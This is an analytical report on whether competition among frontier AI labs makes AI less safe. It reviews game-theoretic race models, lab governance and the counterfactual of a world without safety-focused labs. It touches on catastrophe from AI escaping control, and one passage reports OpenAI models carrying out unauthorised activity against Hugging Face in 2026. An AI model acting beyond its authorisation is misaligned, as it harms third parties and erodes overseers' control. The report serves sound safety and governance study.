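# Does competition among AI labs make AI less safe, and what would the race look like without safety-focused labs?

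## The two questions and how they could be answered

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment. Several of their leaders also say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, for instance if a model pursued goals its developers never intended and escaped their control. In November 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" between the labs a bad thing, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

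Does competition among frontier labs make what they build less safe? And how would AI development differ without labs founded or staffed by people worried about AI risk, of which Anthropic is the best known? Answering the second question means comparing the actual world with one in which only commercially driven labs build frontier AI, meaning labs that do safety work only as far as customers, law, liability or reputation give them reason to.

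An answer to one question does not settle the other. If competition lowers safety, a safety-focused lab might still do good, because its rivals would race with or without it and its presence makes at least one racer careful. Or it might do harm by giving the other labs one more competitor to outrun. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which getting from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain takes about 28 months with two labs and 18 with three. But the labs in the model are identical, so it does not resolve the dispute over whether a careful entrant would speed up the others as much as a careless one.

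*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) includes the argument that a monopoly held by one responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. But founding a new lab to become that developer initially adds a competitor.

### The labs, and what "safety-focused" means

The main frontier labs at the end of 2026 are these:

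- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. Its stated purpose, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, is to ensure that AI benefits everyone.
- OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of making artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefit all of humanity. After a restructuring in October 2025 its nonprofit foundation holds 26 percent of the business and Microsoft 27 percent, by the count in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*
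- Anthropic is the work of seven founders who left OpenAI in 2020 and who still hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, as Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported. Its shares began trading in November 2026, at a value above $1 trillion.
- xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and his rocket company SpaceX owns it.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, builds its models inside a listed advertising business.
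- Several Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, release capable models that anyone can download.

In this report, a safety-focused lab is a frontier lab whose founders aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI, or whose governing documents include that aim, and which keeps a substantial team working on it. Labs fit this definition to varying degrees, and different measures of fit give different results.

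Stated aims are the easiest kind of evidence to produce. OpenAI's mission statement for 2023 referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but its tax filing for 2024 omits the word "safely", as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* pointed out. The deletion doesn't show whether anyone stopped working on safety, or how many people did.

The labs differ less in legal form than one might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose boards must weigh a public mission against shareholders' interests but can decide how much weight to give each. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the share that gives them their votes. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth, whose appointment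 needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) adds that the trust can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. The trust therefore constrains outside investors much more than it constrains the founders.

The share of staff and computing power that labs devote to safety would be a better measure if they all calculated it the same way and published it. Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it went public, but that total does not show how many worked on safety.

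Binding commitments are the hardest test because they require a lab to give something up. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to delay dangerous models. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new wording, under which the promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This exception makes the promise weakest when rivals are close behind. Even so, Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-focused lab in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have missions and safety teams of their own, are somewhere in between, and Meta and xAI are nearer the commercial end.

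### Race, competitive pressure and safety effort

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) defines a technological race as a competition "in which the largest reward goes to the first company". A slightly wider definition is more useful here. A race is any competition that rewards developers for arriving earlier than their rivals, so that each gains by speeding up, even if the winner doesn't take everything.

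Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defines competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with its own effort, while the others' effort stays the same. If a lottery decides the winner, the pressure is zero because effort changes nothing. The pressure is also close to zero for a competitor so far ahead or behind that a little more effort hardly changes its chance of winning.

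Some arithmetic makes this concrete. In Gan's model each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so that a year multiplies them by 2.5. Apply that rule to just two labs and ask what one of them gains by arriving a month sooner:

| Position against the rival | Chance of winning | Gain from one month more |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | 14% | 0.9 points |
| 12 months behind | 29% | 1.6 points |
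| Level | 50% | 1.9 points |
| 12 months ahead | 71% | 1.5 points |
| 24 months ahead | 86% | 0.9 points |

The extra month is worth about twice as much to a lab level with its rival as to one two years ahead or behind. With three labs, the pressure is greatest on a lab that has an even chance of beating both rivals, which on these numbers takes a lead of about nine months if those rivals are level with each other. The 1.08 figure is an assumption in Gan's scenario, not a measurement of the AI market. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best this month, arriving early matters less and every value in the column shrinks.

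So the number of labs is a poor measure of competitive pressure. A newcomer adds little pressure while it trails by years, but a good deal once it catches up. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI in the commercial race by June 2026, so it cannot argue that it is too far behind to add much pressure.

Safety effort means the staff, computing power and time that a lab spends on reducing risk instead of on capability or speed. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a trade-off between spending resources on performance, which raises the chance of winning, and spending them on safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If one lab moves resources from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' worsen, which gives them a reason to do the same. According to the 2019 paper, this "race to the bottom"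 can continue until even the winner gains little from winning.

Competition does reward some safety work, though, because a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass its user sells better. Dafoe suggests reserving the word "safety" in this debate for the part that does not also help a lab win. Much of the disagreement about whether competition harms safety comes from people who have different parts in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats competition as a source of danger but concedes that it does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result. A lab is least likely to recover what it spends on preventing a catastrophe that would harm every lab and the public, whichever lab caused it, because it bears the whole expense and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

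### The world without the lab

The effect of a safety-focused lab depends on what would have happened without it, and there are at least three possibilities. Under removal, nobody takes the lab's place, so the race has one fewer competitor. Under replacement, a commercially driven lab gets its customers, investors and chips, so the number of competitors stays the same and the only difference is how one of them behaves. Under dispersal, the lab never exists and its people work at commercial labs instead.

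The choice of counterfactual greatly affects the answer. In an invented example, a safety-focused lab employs 300 safety researchers and each of its two rivals employs 100, for a total of 500. Removing the lab leaves 200. Replacing it with a lab like the other two leaves 300. Dispersing its staff leaves 350 if half of its safety researchers would have done the same work at the rivals. By headcount, the lab looks most valuable under removal, but that is also the case in which its existence intensified the race most. Under dispersal, the lab's capability researchers would also have strengthened the rivals.

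None of the three versions is obviously right. Funding and customers seem likely to go to another lab, which favours replacement. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. Staff are harder to replace. Many of Anthropic's staff went there because "safety was the guiding light", as the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps told NPR, and some of them might never have joined a commercial lab otherwise. A realistic alternative history would probably mix all three versions, in proportions that change over the years.

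Within any of these versions, a safety-focused lab can affect the outcome through six channels.

The lab's effect on the pace of AI development is the most contested. It trains frontier models itself and gives other labs a reason to hurry. NPR reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate. The lab's own safety effort weighs against this, including the research it does, the tests it runs and the models it holds back. Its research and practice also affect the safety of other labs' models, and these spillovers could matter more than anything it does to its own.

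Rivals also respond to what the lab does, in ways that are hard to predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the company's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Rivals copy the careful lab if this works, and take the business it declines if it doesn't. The lab also affects the field through hiring. Its safety mission may attract people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, but it may also draw people away from rivals that need them more.

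The last channel is public warnings and law. Executives who build frontier models can speak about the dangers with an authority that outsiders lack, and they may have selfish reasons to want rules. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. But Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the AI companies had stalled any meaningful regulation for years, and he did not exempt Anthropic.

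### Safety work, incidents and risk

People who argue about whether AI is becoming safer often conflate three outcomes: how much safety work labs do, how many things visibly go wrong, and how likely a catastrophe is.

More safety work may not reduce risk proportionately. Gan supposes that each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge. If labs kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe in his scenario would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But safer models make moving fast less dangerous, so the labs speed up, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. These percentages come from a worked example and are not forecasts. The offset is quite general, and drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

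Incident counts are an even less reliable measure. A lab that looks harder for failures and publishes what it finds will have more of them on record than one that does neither. Incidents also prompt safety work. After OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, its president Greg Brockman said at the event that TheWrap covered. If a later comparison found that labs with more security staff had had more serious incidents, it would not show that the staff caused them.

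No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, and years without one are weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 1 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe over a year would be about 11 percent. That would be alarmingly high, yet about nine years in ten would pass without a catastrophe.

### Why nobody can test this directly

The ideal experiment would run the history of AI many times, with and without safety-focused labs, and compare the results. But we have only one history, with perhaps half a dozen frontier labs. These labs differ in age, owners, customers and country as well as in their concern for safety, so no statistical method can isolate the effect of that concern with much confidence. Most of the relevant data are also secret. When asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman said that he did not know, and that Anthropic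 did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* (Burga, 2024) reported that current and former employees of the two labs had complained in a 2024 open letter that the public knew even less.

That leaves indirect evidence. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, which makes them useful for finding arguments that sound valid but are not. For example, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that lags does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So even in theory, competition does not always make people reckless. But a model cannot provide evidence that real labs meet its assumptions.

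Experiments put people into a simulated race and vary one condition at a time, so they are the only evidence in this report that can directly test cause and effect. Their weakness is that the simulation differs from the real race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe moves brought players higher immediate payoffs and faster progress, but also a greater chance of a setback if they won or tied. That setback fell on the player who had taken the risk, whereas the danger that most worries people about frontier AI would fall on everyone.

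Other industries offer natural experiments, in which a merger or a change in the law alters competition in some markets but not others. The stakes and the firms are real, but a hospital or an airline can survive an accident and learn from it, which may not be possible after the worst AI accident. Studying AI labs directly avoids the need for an analogy. Researchers can establish whether testing periods became shorter or which labs publish more, but a difference between two labs may come from the people they hired, who might have behaved the same way elsewhere. Case histories help with this by tracing a single decision closely, including what a lab announced, what its rivals did next and how soon, and whether they had planned to do it anyway.

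What the race would look like without safety-focused labs is a matter of judgement, and any answer has to state which version of that world it assumes. Two people can agree on every fact about Anthropic's safety research and its effect on the race, yet reach different verdicts because one expects that a commercial lab would have taken Anthropic's place and the other expects that no lab would have.

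## What formal models say about competition and safety

A formal model of an AI race specifies each lab's options and what it stands to gain or lose. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. In most of these models competition lowers safety, though the reasons differ, and in some of them labs slow down voluntarily once the danger or the liability is high enough.

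### Racing to the precipice

Much of this literature starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could build the AI with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety affects the chance of a disaster. A winner with safety 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one, and a disaster destroys all the value for everyone.

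The model's remaining parameter is enmity, meaning hostility between teams. A team gets 1 if it wins safely. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus the enmity, so a fully hostile team gets 0 and a half-hostile one gets 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives two reasons why enmity might be low. Coming first may not bring much advantage, or a disaster may threaten a wider economy that the firms care about.

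Suppose team A has capability 0.7, team B has 0.5, both know this, and hostility is 0.5. If A chooses safety 0.6, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.1, and B can beat it with any safety just under 0.4. Winning is then worth nearly 0.4 to B, while losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so B undercuts A and wins. If A chooses safety 0.4 instead, B would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is already worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. B gains nothing by undercutting A, so A wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

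In general, the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With full hostility, that level would be only 0.2 for A, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent. With hostility of 0.2 or less, A could take every precaution and still win.

More teams make this worse because they shrink the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second-best is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

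Information also matters. Suppose two fully hostile teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 wins about one percent more often. It gains its whole safety level in those extra cases, and loses 0.01 in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. The two balance when safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the teams know all the capabilities, it averages 67 percent. The same reasoning gives the other values here:

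| Teams | Fully hostile, know nothing | Fully hostile, know everything | Half hostile, know nothing | Half hostile, know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors likewise conclude that more teams, more hostility between them, and more knowledge of capabilities can each increase the danger. Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. Two fully hostile, fully informed teams each expect a sixth of the value at stake, but each could expect half if both took every precaution.

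The model is weakest as evidence on whether competition ever rewards safety, because it assumes that precautions always slow a team down and never attract customers. The teams also choose only once, so they can't respond to what their rivals do. The model also assumes that a losing team's carelessness harms no one, which is hard to believe of labs whose models are dangerous before anyone has won.

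### When information about rivals helps

In the model, knowledge raises risk on average, but the effect varies considerably from race to race. When two fully hostile teams compete, knowledge leads to lower risk than ignorance if one team is ahead by more than 0.5, which happens in one race out of four.

In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare three situations: no competitor knows any competitor's capability, each knows only its own, and all know everyone's. They also vary how decisive a small lead is, whereas in Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. They find that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

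In their model, revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Competitors who learn that they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead, but one that learns it is far behind may give up the prize. A lab that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, and could put more into safety if it knew the rival's real position.

Whether labs should publish what their models can do depends partly on how close the race is. If the leaders are almost level, better information about capabilities could make them less careful. This result assumes that competitors set their safety level once and cannot change it. In later models, where competitors can respond to each other, the case for openness is stronger.

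### More firms and a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm with no rivals can devote a lot to safety without losing the prize. When the same chips and engineers are split among several firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed because a rival might get there first. The industry's total resources stay the same, so whatever firms add to speed they take from safety.

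The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value to a firm of achieving artificial general intelligence turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. Wioletta Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 1,000 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent whoever wins. A firm that is sure to win expects 88 minus 120, or −32, while a firm that stays out and lets a rival win expects −120. Joining with an even chance of winning gives it an expected 44 minus 120, or −76, which is better than staying out. But if joining raised the chance of catastrophe by more than about 4 percentage points,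 the firm would do better to stay out.

Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival forward. It also makes the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. Dziuda therefore prefers limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, rather than only restricting resources.

The model's assumption of a fixed pool of resources is open to question. It fits a shortage of chips or researchers fairly well, but it fits investment less well, since a new lab may attract money that nobody would otherwise have put into AI. The assumption applies to a safety-focused lab if its staff and chips would have gone to other labs anyway. If the lab brought new resources into the industry, it enlarged the pool as well as dividing it, and the model's result on fragmentation doesn't cover that case.

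### The price of a month's delay

Gan drops the fixed pool and lets each lab keep its own computing power as others enter. Each lab chooses what share of that power to spend on capability research, while its safety effort stays fixed. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, so under Gan's main assumptions an extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks. A lab accepts the extra month only if this reduction exceeds a threshold.

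For three evenly matched labs, the hurdle is 2.75 percent a month, the share of its expected payoff that a lab loses by delaying. Arriving a month earlier raises that payoff by 0.25 percent because the lab gets it sooner. It also raises the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3 to 35 percent, a relative increase of 5 percent. Since the prize makes up half of everything the labs have at stake, this adds another 2.5 percent to the expected payoff.

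But a lab that waits alone removes only the danger from its own models, a third of what would disappear if all three waited. So it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

The hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total stake. If a common rule limits every lab at once, no lab gains on another and the whole reduction in danger counts, so the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent a month.

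This difference in hurdles produces very different races. Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, which is close to stopping. The same progress then takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. If the rule can delay arrival by no more than a year, it can lower that chance only to 47 percent.

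The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The 50 percent research share is an assumption, and Gan chooses κ so that racing labs pick exactly that share. The exercise shows how strongly the prize would have to attract labs for them to race this hard, but it can't show that real labs do.

The hurdle combines two problems. Labs compete for a prize that one of them will win however fast they all move, and each counts only part of the danger it adds for everyone. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted the full danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33 percent.

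How much blame the prize gets therefore depends on which problem one removes first. The two multiply each other: a lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain, including the prize. The split also changes in a version where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe:

| | Racing risk 75% | Racing risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing lab, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
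| Hurdle under a common rule, per month | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Prize's share of the extra risk, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

So at the lower risk, the shared hazard explains more than the prize does. Below a racing risk of about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted danger are enough to push labs past a 50 percent research share without the prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those answers don't assume a race at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the case where the prize dominates is pessimistic.

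If every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs in Gan's model would again offset part of the gain by racing faster. The racing risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety effort under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

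Here too, the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two racing labs to 81 percent with four. These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the others may race less hard, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In one surprising exception, labs would choose to slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and every lab's research would move the same shared frontier. This is more a benchmark than a proposal, because real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

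### When self-interested firms hold back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety. Once either does, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, which are all they care about.

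In one setting, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit growth rises by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, and racing is the only equilibrium.

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm loses half of 2, or 1, by slowing to the pace of safety. When the hazard is above 1, the firm does better by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows. Mutual racing then can't last, and the firms pace themselves.

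When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both outcomes are possible. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, in units of current profit. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, so neither firm wants to slow down first, even though both would prefer to pace together.

In this model, firms that race forever will eventually have a disaster, even if the risk each month is small. They race when the hazard is low because they expect to profit before the disaster happens.

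In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the pace of safety. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. The difference matters for judging a safety-focused lab, because its research might either persuade rivals that they would lose little by holding back or encourage them to go faster. Neither model is enough to determine which would happen, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever firms spend on it, and Gan's labs can't respond to each other's moves during the race.

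Pacing is harder when firms use new models internally before releasing them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay before release is short enough.

In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops advancing its technology can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no earlier than a monopolist would and no later than a limit that the model defines. When a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by the same proportion at every level of the firm's own technology, that limit is the monopolist's stopping point, so two competitors stop there too. Competition therefore doesn't always push the technology further, even when firms are entirely selfish.

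That result requires each firm to see clearly what the other is doing and to trust that it is rational. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop, racing until disaster is the only equilibrium. Faster news can also backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

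### Liability, customers and the date of release

Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose products may be unsafe. Each firm can release now, or test privately and release later. If a released product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the firm then withdraws the product and pays for part of the damage. If the first product released proves safe, its firm keeps more than half the market after the rival releases its own.

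Suppose that private testing always finds the flaw, so an early release teaches nothing extra. If early release loses money on average, the two firms would earn most together by waiting. But the first mover's advantage may tempt them. Say that each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, that the risks of the two products are half correlated, that the first mover keeps 70 percent of the market and that future profits count as much as present ones. Getting in first is then worth 0.144 of one period's monopoly profit, and the outcome depends on liability:

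| Liability for an unsafe product, in periods of profit | Average result of an early release | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.1 | Both release early |
| 5 | −0.2 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 6 | −0.4 | Both wait |

In the middle row, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. In the last row, liability stops the race even though the number of competitors is unchanged.

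In the same model, the right liability for a monopolist equals the harm to society divided by 1 plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If a catastrophe would do damage worth 100 times the profit, and consumers gain four times as much as the firm, the right liability is 20 times the profit. This is less than the full damage because the firm doesn't collect the consumers' benefit. With two firms, the formula aligns their joint interest with society's, but the advantage of going first can still start a race.

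Firms release early too rarely when their products share the same flaws and private tests are poor, because each waits for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the firms go from racing to waiting for each other. When the chance is high enough, neither would release early, with or without competition.

All of this assumes that a firm can withdraw its product before it does more damage, and that the firm can pay for the damage already done. If a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth, liability deters the company no more than bankruptcy does, and after the worst catastrophes there may be no court left to enforce it. So the result is much more reassuring about faulty products than about a loss of control over AI.

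Customers who value safety don't necessarily slow the race either. Choi and colleagues note that the first mover's larger market share can be read as a premium for a product with a proven record. But a firm gets that record by releasing its product, so the premium rewards early release. Customers would reward caution more reliably if they could judge safety before release, for instance from independent tests. In Armstrong's and Gan's models, customers have no influence on safety, so the models leave out the most obvious way competition could improve it.

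### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects an argument often made by people who favour racing, that if their own side doesn't build the technology, somebody worse will. The paper models this argument as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It argues that racing leaves less room for caution and for society to adapt, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A post on the LessWrong forum, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also disputes the argument and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

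Those estimates do matter, as a simple game shows. Two labs compete for a prize of 100. If both pace themselves there is no danger and each expects 50. A lab that races alone expects 80 and leaves 20 to the other, and if both race each expects 50 again. Racing by either lab brings the same risk of a catastrophe that wipes out everything. One lab's expected payoff is then:

| Rival's choice | Lab's choice | 10% risk | 50% risk |
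|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 50 | 50 |
| Paces | Races | 72 | 40 |
| Races | Paces | 18 | 10 |
| Races | Races | 45 | 25 |

At a 10 percent risk, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 50 percent, a lab does best by copying its rival. The switch between the two happens at 37.5 percent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe the high-risk situation as a problem of coordination, not competition.

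When the rival races, though, the size of the risk doesn't affect the choice, because racing is worth two and a half times as much as pacing in both columns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the risk canceling out in a similar way to argue that even an enormous catastrophe wouldn't deter the competitors. In the simple game, the risk cancels out only for a lab that is sure its rival will race. If the rival might hold back, the size of the risk can determine whether racing or pacing is the better choice.

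In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is unlikely to hold without enforcement, because each lab gains by breaking it. In a coordination game, each lab gains by keeping the promise as long as it believes the others will too, so good monitoring may be enough.

Lab leaders' public statements don't reveal which game they think they are in. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked if he would back a pause that all his rivals were sure to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone paused than everyone raced. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know what each man would do if his rivals had already stopped and could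 not see whether he had.

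## What the models say when one competitor cares more about safety

In most of the models described so far, the labs are identical. If one lab becomes more careful, it adds less danger itself, and its rivals adjust their speed because it is now easier to beat. Total danger falls by more than the careful lab's own reduction if the rivals also slow down. If they speed up, they offset some of that reduction, and possibly all of it.

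### Do rivals slow down or speed up?

Suppose one of several labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research a little. Each rival's chance of winning the commercial prize rises, which changes the value of another month's head start in two opposite ways. The rival's chance is now closer to 50%, where an extra month raises it most. But the rival also expects more from the future, all of which a catastrophe would destroy, so the same increase in its chance of winning is worth less relative to what it could lose.

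If the prize is large enough, the second effect is stronger and rivals slow down. Gan's condition for this is Π/B > N(N−2), where Π is the prize, B is the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and N is the number of labs. Equivalently, the prize must be more than (N−2)/(N−1) of everything the labs have at stake (Π + NB).

| Number of labs | Π/B must exceed | Prize's share of the total stake must exceed |
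|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 15 | 75% |
| 6 | 24 | 80% |

If one of two labs shows a little restraint, any prize is enough to make its rival slow down too. With six labs, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up unless the prize is more than four fifths of the total. Gan's main example has three labs and assumes a prize of exactly half the total, so a small change by one lab has no effect on the others. These thresholds apply only to small departures from an even race.

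Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, as UChicago Harris (2026) summarises it, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A new government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could also offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence and encourage private firms to be more careful. The paper's abstract claims these benefits only "in some environments". A public project also doesn't need to win customers or satisfy investors, so the result may not apply to a private lab that does.

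Half-measures can do harm. Take again the two half-hostile teams from the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, where the leader selfishly chose safety 0.4. Now let the leader commit to a safety level in public, and let its rival respond:

| Leader's safety | Who wins | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.3 | 70% |
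| 0.6 | Rival | Just under 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | Rival | Just under 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0 | Rival | Just under 0.8 | 20% |

At a commitment of 0.5, the leader takes enough precautions to lose the race but still competes too hard for its rival to win safely. Only a commitment above 0.6 improves on selfish behaviour. If the leader left the race altogether, the rival would have no competitor and could take every precaution.

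Rivals also have to believe the commitment. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the labs to keep to a common pace would fail because each would gain by speeding up again. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models rival states, finds that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since the cheater would suffer too. But the other side must be able to detect cheating that aims only at finishing first in order to deter it. Even detectable cheating becomes hard to deter when the race seems nearly over, because little time remains to punish it. By the same reasoning, a lab that wants rivals to respond to its caution would need to let outsiders check early on how it uses its computing power.

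### One cautious lab among three

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three racing labs cuts its research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the share under the best common rule. Its rivals cut theirs to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

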